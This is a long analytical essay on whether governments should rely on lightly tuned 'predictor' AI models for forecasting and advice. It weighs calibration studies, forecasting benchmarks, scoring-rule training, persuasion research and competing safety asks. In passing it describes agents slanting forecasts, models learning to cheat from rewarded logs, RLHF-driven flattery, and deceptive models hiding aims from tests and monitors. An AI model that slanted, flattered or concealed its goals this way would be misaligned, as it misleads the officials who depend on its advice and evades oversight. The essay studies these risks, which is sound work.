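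The case that RL adds new abilities is stronger for long tasks with tools. Epoch AI thinks RL lets models complete tasks that earlier models could not manage with any amount of computing per question, including many of METR's tests of autonomous work. This is largely because RL teaches a model to use a very long answer productively. The evidence in 2026 suggests that RL mainly improves reliability on short problems and adds a good deal of new ability on long ones.

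Yue's result supports the tier less than it seems to. A hundred attempts at a maths problem are useful if a program can pick out the correct one. If a base model writes a hundred different forecasts for the pension fund's bank, nobody can pick out the best until the year is over. The fund's analysts can average the forecasts to reduce random error, but that helps less than finding one right answer among a hundred. It is also unclear whether RL would improve the forecasts, since most of the evidence concerns problems whose answers a program can check.

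### Base models that learn from agents

The line between pretraining and RL has also become less clear. Kourabi and Patel report that companies save logs of their agents' practice runs and train later models on them during "mid-training", a late stage of next-token training on selected material. Singh, who leads pretraining at Arcee AI, describes an Nvidia recipe that includes example conversations in pretraining. He recommends ignoring the names of the stages and asking only whether a model is learning to continue text or learning from rewards.

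A base model can pick up useful habits of reasoning by copying an RL-trained model, so a tier that avoids RL would lag less than it otherwise would. But the base model may copy unwanted behaviour too. Suppose a company runs an agent on 1,000 tasks, keeps the logs of the 50 successes and trains the next base model to predict them. Although the new model never receives a reward, it learns only from rewarded behaviour. If the agent achieved some of those successes by cheating, the new model learns to cheat. Gwern similarly describes imitation as a form of RL on a fixed set of data.

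Advocates can therefore no longer rely on a promise of "pretraining only" to decide whether a model belongs in the tier. They would have to ask where the training text came from and how the developer selected it. At least one developer, Microsoft, can give a fairly clean answer. According to Singh, it left synthetic data out of the recipe for MAI-Thinking-1 and tried to filter other models' writing from the web pages it used. Microsoft later trained the model with RL, but a snapshot from before then would have been much closer to a pure predictor than most. Scientist AI should handle model-written text differently, by recording an agent's log as something an agent wrote.

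Base models are also changing in a way that may make them worse forecasters. Singh puts web text at roughly 85% of GPT-3's training mixture and 15% of MAI-Thinking-1's, although the two companies may not define the category the same way. Code and science have replaced much of the web text, because developers now design base models as starting points for reasoning models and agents. A model learns little about coalition governments or bank depositors from code. If this continues, snapshots will fall behind in the tier's subjects even as their scores on code improve.

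### The cost of keeping up, and who wants the result

A purpose-built predictor faces the widest gap in resources. Even with the full grant from Canada and Germany, LawZero's known funds come to about $250 million, roughly a twentieth of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Bengio says a frontier-scale version needs billions of dollars.

Smaller companies have built respectable models on budgets like this. Denain and Wu report that the Chinese developer Z.ai spent $216 million on research computing in a year and its rival MiniMax spent $141 million. But companies behind the frontier can save money by copying methods that have worked for others. Nobody has trained a large model on LawZero's objective, so LawZero would have to pay for its own experiments, and the grant also has to cover salaries.

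Starting from an open model would be far cheaper. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had already pretrained and released. LawZero could do something similar and start only as far behind the frontier as the best open models are, but it would lose its safety guarantees.

Laboratories' own snapshots are the cheapest option, and each new model provides another one. A snapshot from 2026 benefits from all recent progress in pretraining and lacks only what RL adds. For this version of the ask, demand may be a greater obstacle than cost. Outsiders reportedly could get access to GPT-4's base model but mostly did not want it.

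That is some evidence against a tier, though it reflects convenience as well as ability, since a base model is awkward to question. Light training by imitation would mostly fix that. Low demand also matters less for a research tier than for an advice tier, which needs officials to use it, because a few dozen researchers could learn a great deal from a model that nobody else wanted.

### Where a lag would hurt

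Supporters reply that a predictor only has to keep up in the work the tier is meant for. Gwern's point about speed is weak for that work. A trading firm loses money while it waits for a person to approve an order, but a cabinet deciding whether to rescue a bank will want to deliberate no matter what the software recommends. The ministers are accountable for the decision, so removing them would not be an improvement.

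Ord gives a reason to think that agents will lead only in a narrow range of subjects. Late in pretraining, a model learns roughly three bits of information from each token. In RL, it may write 10,000 tokens on a long reasoning problem, or a million on a long agentic task, and learn only whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit. He suggests that RL therefore produces depth in the subjects that laboratories train on, but not the breadth that pretraining gives. He acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a bit about success may be worth more than a bit about the wording of a text. If he is broadly right, RL on code and mathematics will do less to improve election forecasts.

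A lag would hurt most in research, since agents can run experiments, write code and search for proofs. But governments can often manage without a trustworthy adviser there, because a computer can check a proof whoever wrote it and other scientists can repeat an experiment. The tier could leave most research to agents and concentrate on forecasts and policy advice, where checking is slow or impossible.

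Bengio argues that an honest predictor may be more capable than today's models. A possible reason is that the model he proposes would work out the facts behind thousands of conflicting reports, so it should cope better with a new situation than a model that has learned how such reports usually read. There is no evidence yet for or against this.

The lag officials could accept depends on how often an agent would slant its advice. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's probabilities typically miss the true ones by three percentage points and a predictor's miss by six. A miss adds its square to the expected Brier score, so the agent's errors add 0.0009 and the predictor's add 0.0036. If the agent also shifted some of its forecasts by ten points towards the answer it preferred, each shift would add another 0.01. The predictor would have the better average score only if the agent did this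 in more than 27% of its forecasts. On accuracy alone, then, a government should tolerate a fair amount of slanting. But an average weights all questions equally, and an agent might slant only its forecasts on the few that matter most to it.

A government could also consult both systems. With the errors above, an honest agent and the predictor would typically differ by about seven points, so a single ten-point slant would be hard to notice. But over 20 forecasts on the same subject, random differences would average out to about 1.5 points, and a steady ten-point slant would be obvious. The slant would still show if the predictor's errors were twice as large. The comparison works only if the predictor has no steady bias of its own on that subject and has not learned the agent's bias by training on text that agents wrote.

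## How well lightly tuned models forecast and advise

The three-point and six-point errors in that comparison were illustrative, and nobody seems to have published the real figures for a strong base model and an agent made from it. Advocates therefore have to estimate the lag from related evidence about whether the confidence of models with little or no reinforcement learning matches their accuracy, what the most accurate forecasting systems consist of, and how different rewards change the advice a model gives.

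### Knowing how sure to be

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models are calibrated when they answer ordinary questions. The researchers asked each model the same question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers meant Paris, the model was 70% confident. A calibrated model's most common answer would be right on about 70% of the questions where it was 70% confident.

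The researchers ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using school maths, competition maths, trivia and factual questions chosen to be hard. Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered immediately in a phrase or a sentence. Chat versions were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. Preference training may be part of the cause. A version of Mistral 7B trained only by imitation stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained to prefer some answers to others did not.

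Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the loss used in pretraining. Suppose a model gives 70% to answers that are right only 60% of the time. If each answer counts only as right or wrong, the model's average penalty on those questions is 0.696, and lowering the probability to 60% would cut it to 0.673. Pretraining tends to find such easy improvements, as long as the model can tell before it starts writing how likely it is to give each answer. Imitation training uses the same loss, so it applies the same pressure, while preference training doesn't.

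Before a model works through a hard maths problem, it can't foresee which answer it will reach. As the theory predicts, base models lost their calibration in maths when they reasoned step by step, though they erred towards underconfidence. On the school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even when well under 100% of attempts reached it.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, seem to contradict this. They report that "base" models are badly overconfident in maths, with a calibration error above 0.3, meaning that confidence and accuracy typically differ by more than 30 percentage points. They used RLVR to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems. Across five tests, its accuracy rose from 49% to 60% and its calibration error fell from 0.311 to 0.248. But calibration error can fall just because a very confident model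 is right more often, and on a measure that counts only overconfidence, the model's score rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

The disagreement arises mostly because the two teams use the word "base" differently. Nakkiran and colleagues use it for models that have only been pretrained. Ma and colleagues use it for whatever model they had before their own training began, and the Qwen and Llama models they tested had already been post-trained. Nakkiran's team would have classed both as chat models and expected them to be overconfident. The teams also measured confidence differently, one by agreement among 50 answers and the other mainly by the probability of a single written answer. The 2026 results are therefore not evidence that pretraining leaves models overconfident in maths.

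When the Qwen model stated its confidence in words, its overconfidence fell during RLVR training, from 0.426 to 0.363, so RLVR did not make every kind of confidence worse. But the stated figures also became less informative. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the model expressed more confidence in the right one 61% of the time before training and only 53% of the time afterward, barely better than chance. This matters for advice because officials read a model's words and rarely see its internal probabilities.

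Ma and colleagues largely corrected the model's overconfidence by adding a second reward for stating a confidence close to its actual success rate. Calibration error fell to 0.128, with no loss of accuracy compared with ordinary RLVR. The overconfidence therefore seems to come from rewarding only correct answers, and developers can use reinforcement learning without causing it.

Outsiders can't easily check whether companies do this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI had published such results for GPT-4, showing how RLHF changed the model's calibration.

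Good calibration on trivia is encouraging for the tier, but it doesn't establish skill at forecasting. A model's confidence may match its accuracy on capital cities but not on next year's elections. Even calibrated forecasts can be useless for telling one case from another, as in the bank rescue example.

### Accuracy on questions about the future

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), is the main test that compares AI with expert human forecasters. Every two weeks it poses 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. Software generates half of them from data such as inflation rates and counts of riots, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments.

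In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 led all the AI models, with a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). GPT-4 had scored 0.131. This looked very promising for the tier, because GPT-4.5 finished ahead of reasoning models such as o3 without heavy reasoning training.

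GPT-4.5's lead came from the market questions, where the prompt included the current market price. GPT-4.5 mostly copied that price. Its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994 and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. On the data questions, which had no price to copy, o3 did best. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the researchers had to estimate the gap between them from other models' scores. GPT-4.5 was also a finished chat product, so even a clear win would have been only indirect evidence about base models.

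Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, leading entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) had reported the same result for its own system the previous November.

Cassi's system is a scaffold around several language models. It breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and filters the resulting news by relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives the final answer. Torchcast, whose three entries led the preliminary table for data questions, combines models it trained itself with commercial ones. The forecasting website Metaculus surveyed the people who built bots for its spring 2026 tournament, and the ten best-placed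 respondents all used GPT-5.2 or a later model in that series. These are reasoning models trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning.

A predictor could sit inside the same kind of scaffold, since searching, splitting questions and averaging forecasts don't require a model with goals. Advocates need to know how much accuracy they would lose by replacing the models inside it. The closest evidence comes from the Metaculus tournament, where the site ran 65 of its own bots with nearly identical prompts and different models. Eight of the models appeared in both a standard version and one set to reason for longer, and the longer-reasoning version scored higher every time. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 11.3 with more reasoning and 4.6 without.

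That is good evidence that thinking longer improves forecasts, but weaker evidence about training, since the standard versions had generally been through reinforcement learning too. One result in the same table favours the tier. GPT-4.1, an older chat model with no reasoning training, came seventh of the 65 with a prompt tuned for forecasting. It scored 6.8, just ahead of the standard GPT-5.2 at 6.5. The margin of error runs from about 3 to 11, and the special prompt may have helped, so this can't show that the lag is small. But it suggests that a lightly tuned model with access to news can remain competitive.

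More agency may not help much with some kinds of forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting systems, concludes that an agent's ability to look things up and revise its view doesn't by itself show that it forecasts better. The survey cites one experiment on numerical series in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. A ministry that wants to forecast electricity demand may be better off with ordinary statistics than with either a predictor or an agent.

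### A frozen human benchmark and a visible price

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*, objecting that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although research has found that forecasters do better in teams. The company has a commercial interest in the dispute, but FRI itself warns that the comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

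Metaculus avoids this problem by recruiting professionals for each tournament and hiding their forecasts from the bots. In spring 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, too small a lead to rule out luck. Individually, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot. A year earlier, the professional team had won by 20 points per question. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. A 20-point lead means the professionals typically gave the true outcome 22% more probability than the bots did, and a 1.25-point lead means about 1.3% more.

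*The Copier Line* (Dominus, August 2026) checked whether ForecastBench's entrants had added anything to the market price shown in their prompts. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the price.

Dominus also shows how much the models depend on the market price. ForecastBench runs its own simple models with and without the price and rates them on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. On market questions, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

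Scores on this index are also unreliable for comparing different dates. In the spring, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI system scored 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had dropped to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts, because the index changes with the difficulty of the whole pool of questions.

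These objections matter more for the tier than who is ahead. A finance minister can look up a market price without any AI. An independent adviser is useful when no market exists, as for most questions about a particular supplier or a small bank, or when the market is wrong. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and only matched the market. The company says its superforecasters, by contrast, correctly held steady in 2023 when markets overreacted to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Good Judgment chose that example, but it illustrates the kind of judgment an official would be paying for.

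The score of 51.5 shows how poorly the simple models forecast market questions without prices or news. A base model without a scaffold would probably do no better, so a forecasting tier will need one that supplies recent information. Its designers should also decide whether to let the scaffold fetch market prices. Including them will usually improve accuracy, but the minister may then mistake the forecast for an opinion independent of the market's.

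### Learning from questions that have already resolved

Developers can also train a model directly on forecasting. The usual method is reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the probability it believes. One example is the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a score of 0.21 for saying 30% and 0.25 for saying 10%. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is another proper scoring rule.

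In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used the log score to train Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on 5,120 questions whose answers were already known. For each question, the model received only news published before a cutoff date and made four attempts, each with some reasoning and a final probability. Training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of the four. A separate model had determined the answers from later news, without access to the forecasts. The researchers then tested the trained model on questions from a later period, including 293 written by people at Metaculus.

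In August 2026, the same company researchers compared five proper scoring rules in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026). They worked with Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments first identified superforecasters. The team trained GPT-OSS-120B, another reasoning model, on 7,076 questions and tested it on 965 others. The table gives the main results of both experiments.

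| Model | Test questions | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B trained on the log score | 293 from Metaculus | 0.179 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger, without this training | 293 from Metaculus | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 965 from news stories | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained on the Brier score | 965 from news stories | 0.165 | 0.057 |
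| GPT-OSS-120B trained on the log score | 965 from news stories | 0.165 | 0.043 |

The first experiment started from a low point, since a forecaster who always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. The second is more informative. About 28.5% of its test events happened, so always answering 28.5% would have scored 0.204. The model beat that score by 0.018 before training and by 0.039 after, so training roughly doubled its advantage over a constant forecast.

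Much of the gain seems to come from better calibration, since the model improved only slightly at telling which events were likely. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, GPT-OSS-120B gave the higher probability to the one that happened 72.5% of the time before training on the Brier score and 75.1% of the time after. A base model that is already well calibrated might therefore gain less, though nobody has tested this.

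The choice of scoring rule also matters. If a model gives 1% to an event that then happens, its log penalty is twice what it would have been at 10%, but its Brier score is only about a fifth worse. Of the five rules, the log score produced the best calibration, and the Brier score produced the best accuracy by a very small margin. A rule that concentrated on forecasts near 50% left calibration error at 0.095, hardly better than before.

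Most of the researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells forecasting models. The company's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* makes the stronger claim that its own small model, running on a single chip, performs close to superforecasters. The two papers don't establish that, because neither compared the trained models with superforecasters on the same questions. But the January paper's data and trained model are public, so others can check its result.

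### Which rewards a predictor can have

This training uses reinforcement learning, which many of the tier's supporters want to exclude. Whether they should depends on their reason. Bengio's reason is consequence invariance, the requirement that nothing in training depends on the effects of the model's answers. In these experiments, every event was over before training began, so the answers could not affect the events.

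The reward also pushes the model in the same direction as ordinary next-token training would. Turtel and colleagues note in the January paper that maximising the average log score amounts to maximising the probability given to the true outcomes. Bengio and colleagues would let developers use a fixed dataset to choose between versions of a predictor. Reinforcement learning on settled questions seems to satisfy the plain meaning of the requirement.

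The difficulty is the reasoning before the forecast. Training reinforces every word of an attempt that scores well, so the model learns to choose its reasoning for its effect on the final answer. This is goal-directed in a limited sense. Nobody's reaction affects the score, so the model can't gain by deceiving a reader, but it can gain by learning the habits of whoever wrote the questions. For example, only 27% of the events in the second training set happened, so a model can improve its score by leaning towards "no" without learning anything about the world. Bengio and colleagues would judge a component that chooses tools by whether it makes the predictor more accurate. The same standard would allow rewarded reasoning, but their mathematical safety argument has not been extended to such reasoning.

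Supporters who have other reasons to object to rewarding models for planning, as the critics of open-ended reinforcement learning did in 2024, will still dislike this training. But they may worry less about a model that writes a page of notes about a bank than about one that runs software for a week.

A rule that only required outcomes to be fixed would also allow too many kinds of training. The correct answer to a maths problem doesn't depend on what the model writes, so the rule would allow ordinary RLVR on maths, which made Ma and colleagues' model more overconfident. This training rewards guessing, because a model that is 30% sure of an answer gets an average reward of 0.3 for giving it and zero for saying that it doesn't know. Under a proper scoring rule, the same model would get its highest expected score by reporting 30% confidence.

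Any reward used in this tier should therefore depend only on facts settled before training, and the best way to earn it should be to state an honest probability. Human ratings fail the first condition because a model can raise them by pleasing the rater. Rewards for finishing a task with tools fail it because the model's actions help determine the result. An auditor could check both conditions from the event dates and the reward formula, which is much easier than judging how "agentic" a finished model is.

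The training in the two forecasting experiments meets these conditions, but the models they started from do not. Both were reasoning models that had already been through other reinforcement learning, and they may have kept any goals they picked up there. A clean version would start from a base model or one trained only by imitation. Developers would also have to resist the next commercial step, training on feedback from forecasts made after release, which would bring back the incentive to influence events. Turtel and colleagues mention that they are exploring such feedback.

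### Flattery and persuasion

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite 2024 research by Sharma and colleagues which found that RLHF can make models more likely to flatter users by adjusting their confidence to agree with them. If the pension fund's manager mentions that the bank seems sound, such a model may lower its estimate of the chance that the bank will fail, although the remark contains no new information about the bank. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also report that chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the same answer comes from the user. Asking a model to check its own memo is therefore a poor safeguard.

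*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how training affects persuasion. In its experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, most of which had instructions to change the person's mind on a political issue. Participants used a 100-point scale to rate their agreement with statements about the issue before and after the conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

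The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. First, they trained models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, but this made no significant difference. In the second method, a separate model predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind, and the software sent the reply with the highest predicted effect. The second method added 2.3 points to the average effect of two open models. It raised the effect of a small 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o.

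Training methods raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompts by as much as 27%. The most persuasive prompt told models to supply facts and evidence. But Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When prompted to supply facts and evidence, the most persuasive version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, more than most people can check while they talk, compared with fewer than ten under the other prompts.

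These results support the tier's preference for imitation over rewards based on people's reactions. They don't show that ordinary chat training has the same effect, because the researchers deliberately selected for persuasion. But there is a hint that it can. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size and to differ only in OpenAI's post-training, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, slightly more than the researchers estimate a hundredfold increase in computing would add.

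The study also found that, among models with the same light imitation training, larger ones were more persuasive, by 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in computing. A frontier-scale predictor could therefore be very persuasive without any reinforcement learning. The more effective of the study's two methods left the model unchanged and used a scaffold to pick among its replies. A company could put the same scaffold around a certified predictor and choose the honest-looking memo most likely to persuade the client.

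The simplest protection is to have the predictor return only probabilities and let people write the argument. That would limit persuasion a good deal, but officials often want the argument as much as the probability.

### Open-ended thinking and long arguments

Some advice can't be checked against a correct answer. A government deciding how to treat people born decades from now, or judging whether a proposed treaty rests on a confused idea, needs an adviser who can challenge the question itself. The Substack essay that proposes keeping snapshots, published by Inspecting Intelligence, argues that RLVR may damage this ability by narrowing the range of ideas a model produces and by teaching it to give settled-sounding answers to unsettled questions. For example, if asked "Why did Gödel prove that arithmetic is inconsistent?", a good adviser would point out that he proved no such thing, whereas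 a model trained always to produce an answer might explain why he did.

The evidence for these effects is uneven. OpenAI's o3 made up answers to 33% of a set of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. The essay attributes this to grading that rewards a lucky guess and gives nothing for "I don't know". But o1 was also a reasoning model, so the figures compare two amounts or kinds of reinforcement learning and don't directly measure snapshots taken before that training.

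Several studies have found that models' outputs become less varied as post-training proceeds. But these studies mostly count words and phrases, which could become less varied even if a model expresses as many ideas as before. Some of the lost answers were also bad. Researchers described the narrowing in RLHF models in 2022, before RLVR, so a snapshot taken after preference training but before RLVR might already have lost some of its range. The essay's author allows that training may suppress unusual ideas without deleting them, in which case asking for many answers at once could bring some of them back.

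There is also a strong case that lightly tuned models give worse advice, because reinforcement learning has improved the sustained work that good advice can require. Advice on a bank rescue, for example, might run to thirty pages. The adviser has to keep assumptions consistent throughout, check the arithmetic on depositor losses, reconcile conflicting reports, and notice when a late conclusion contradicts an early one. The essay concedes this and suggests that one model might generate ideas while another criticizes them.

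Base models have a partial substitute on short problems, which is to sample many answers and take the most common one. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests on school maths, the most common of 50 answers was usually right. This doesn't work for a long memo, because 50 memos have no most common answer. An analyst could break the memo into small questions and take the most common answer to each, but the analyst or the scaffold would then have to supply the argument that connects the answers.

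A lack of reinforcement learning should therefore hurt forecasting less than the tier's other work. Inspecting Intelligence likewise argues that forecasting is the easiest skill to repair, since many questions resolve and developers can correct a model's probabilities afterwards. Philosophy is at the other extreme because there is almost nothing to grade answers against. Training on an AI judge's opinion of philosophical quality would just pull the model towards the judge's existing beliefs. A lightly tuned snapshot may have its greatest advantage in philosophy, but its weakness at long arguments would also matter most there.

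### The comparison nobody has published

Extending the comparison that the Substack essay proposes would settle much of this. Researchers would test five versions of a single strong model: the base model, a version trained only by imitation, a chat version with RLHF, a reasoning version, and the imitation version further trained on resolved questions with a proper scoring rule. Each version would get the same news from the same scaffold, with no market prices, and would forecast events that had not yet happened. Testing on resolved questions, as the essay suggests, would be quicker, but a model may have seen the answers in training.

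Comparing how well two versions forecast is quite feasible. Suppose the gap between their Brier scores typically varies by 0.2 from one question to the next. Researchers would then need about 800 questions to have a good chance of detecting an average gap of 0.02, which was the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in 2025. ForecastBench poses that many questions in a month.

Advice would take more work to evaluate. Experts could grade memos on real decisions without knowing which version of the model wrote them, and check whether each memo points out false premises and planted errors. To measure flattery, researchers could ask the same question about a bank twice, once as a manager who hopes to keep money there and once as a manager who hopes to withdraw it. An honest adviser should give the same probability that the bank will fail both times. Researchers should also record how much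 each memo shifts its readers' opinions and how many of its claims are true, since the version experts prefer could be the most persuasive rather than the most reliable.

Several developers of open-weight models already release base, chat and reasoning versions of the same model, so outside researchers could run a first round of tests without a lab's permission. To test the strongest models, they would need the snapshots that the least demanding version of the ask would provide.

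## The objection that other safety requests deserve the effort

A laboratory could supply those snapshots cheaply, but advocates would first have to persuade it, and they get few meetings with AI companies and fewer with legislators. Asking for forecasting models would take up meetings they could use for other safety requests. Critics add that a predictor tier leaves the most dangerous systems unchanged. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal OpenAI test, so the break-in would have happened even if finance ministries had been consulting an honest predictor.

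Bengio's own choices give the objection some support. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, on 23 September 2026, he asked for licences and compulsory liability insurance for frontier AI, as in aviation or nuclear energy. He also wanted developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy, and to report every security incident. He spoke only in general terms about making AI safe by design, and never named Scientist AI. In April he had told Wiblin that he now thought a small group using AI to build a dictatorship was probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, and an honest predictor gives no protection against such a group.

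### What advocates were asking for instead

Bengio's most urgent request to the companies is not to let untrusted AI systems design the next generation. A deceptive model could build its own aims into its successor and hide this during any test it recognised. Wiblin expects the companies to go ahead anyway, reassured because an AI they had set to monitor itself had flagged no problems.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build stronger successors, which then do the same. BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement* reports that in September Bengio called for a ban on the fully autonomous form. OpenAI and Anthropic both say this isn't happening yet, although AI already speeds up their research. The ban would therefore affect them little today, whereas the April request would restrict work they are already doing.

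Other groups made similar demands that month. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued with two other organisations during the UN General Assembly, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Several heads of state also jointly called for control of frontier models. In response, Brakel (2026) argued for pressing the companies directly in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*. He is policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

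In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies had made a milder request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to back international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Some signatories had doubts. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

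The US government's response has been mixed. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" on 14 September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. But his administration has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and published an accord that encourages companies to let in outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed the hotline and outlined the legislation he thinks should follow.

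InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, sets out the outline's five parts. Companies would have to assess the risks of training a model or using it internally, as well as releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and evaluators with employee-like access would work inside each company. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. The government could block the training or use of a model whose abilities passed set limits without matching progress on safeguards.

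Anthropic plans to try a shorter wait of 14 days, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who thinks the proposed waiting periods would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules exist. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, likes much of the outline from Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, but doubts that the company will fight for it. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft that would override some state laws and let the government block a model only when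 catastrophe was imminent. Amodei says passing his five principles will be one of his top priorities.

Federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though the White House may resist.

Campaigners for disclosure laws have made the most progress. Anthropic supported bills in California, New York and Illinois, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The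 Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Amodei wrote earlier in the year that advocates had settled for such measures because nothing stronger seemed possible. It is also hard to write a disclosure rule that keeps a reluctant company from complying only on paper. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, noting that Anthropic wrote one safety document for the California law and kept a separate policy of its own.

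### Equal access for outside researchers

Some safety researchers want AI labs to let outside researchers and auditors use roughly the same models as their own staff. In late June 2026, labs were withholding their strongest internal models from almost all of these outsiders. Supporters of equal access fear that this gap will matter more as AI does more of the research. They estimate that the best internal models could speed up outside work between 2 and 60 times as much as the best public ones in the months when that work matters most.

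For now, outsiders mostly negotiate access one case at a time. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards so that METR could evaluate it before release. Access to study a model is different from permission to use it as a research assistant. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for independent evaluators to have funding and sufficient access. Amodei also wants evaluators inside companies, with more access than anyone else outside the staff. They would check whether a company follows the training and safety practices it claims to follow, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. But Mowshowitz thinks the laboratories have not delivered employee-like access in full, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

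This request overlaps with the least demanding version of the tier. A laboratory that already hosts models for outsiders to study could add a snapshot from before heavy reinforcement learning. The worry about secrets applies here too, since a base model may reveal more about its training text than a finished product does. Large laboratories could avoid this by releasing small open models trained like their largest ones, as another proposal would require. If those releases included a copy from each stage of training, anyone could study what reinforcement learning changes. However, a small model may forecast too badly to show whether a large one would be useful.

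### How the requests compare

Expert opinion is little help in choosing between these requests. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts how much they agreed with 50 safety practices for leading laboratories. 98% of them agreed with risk assessments before deployment, outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. But the experts were free to agree with every practice, and the researchers did not ask which ones they would give up to get the others.

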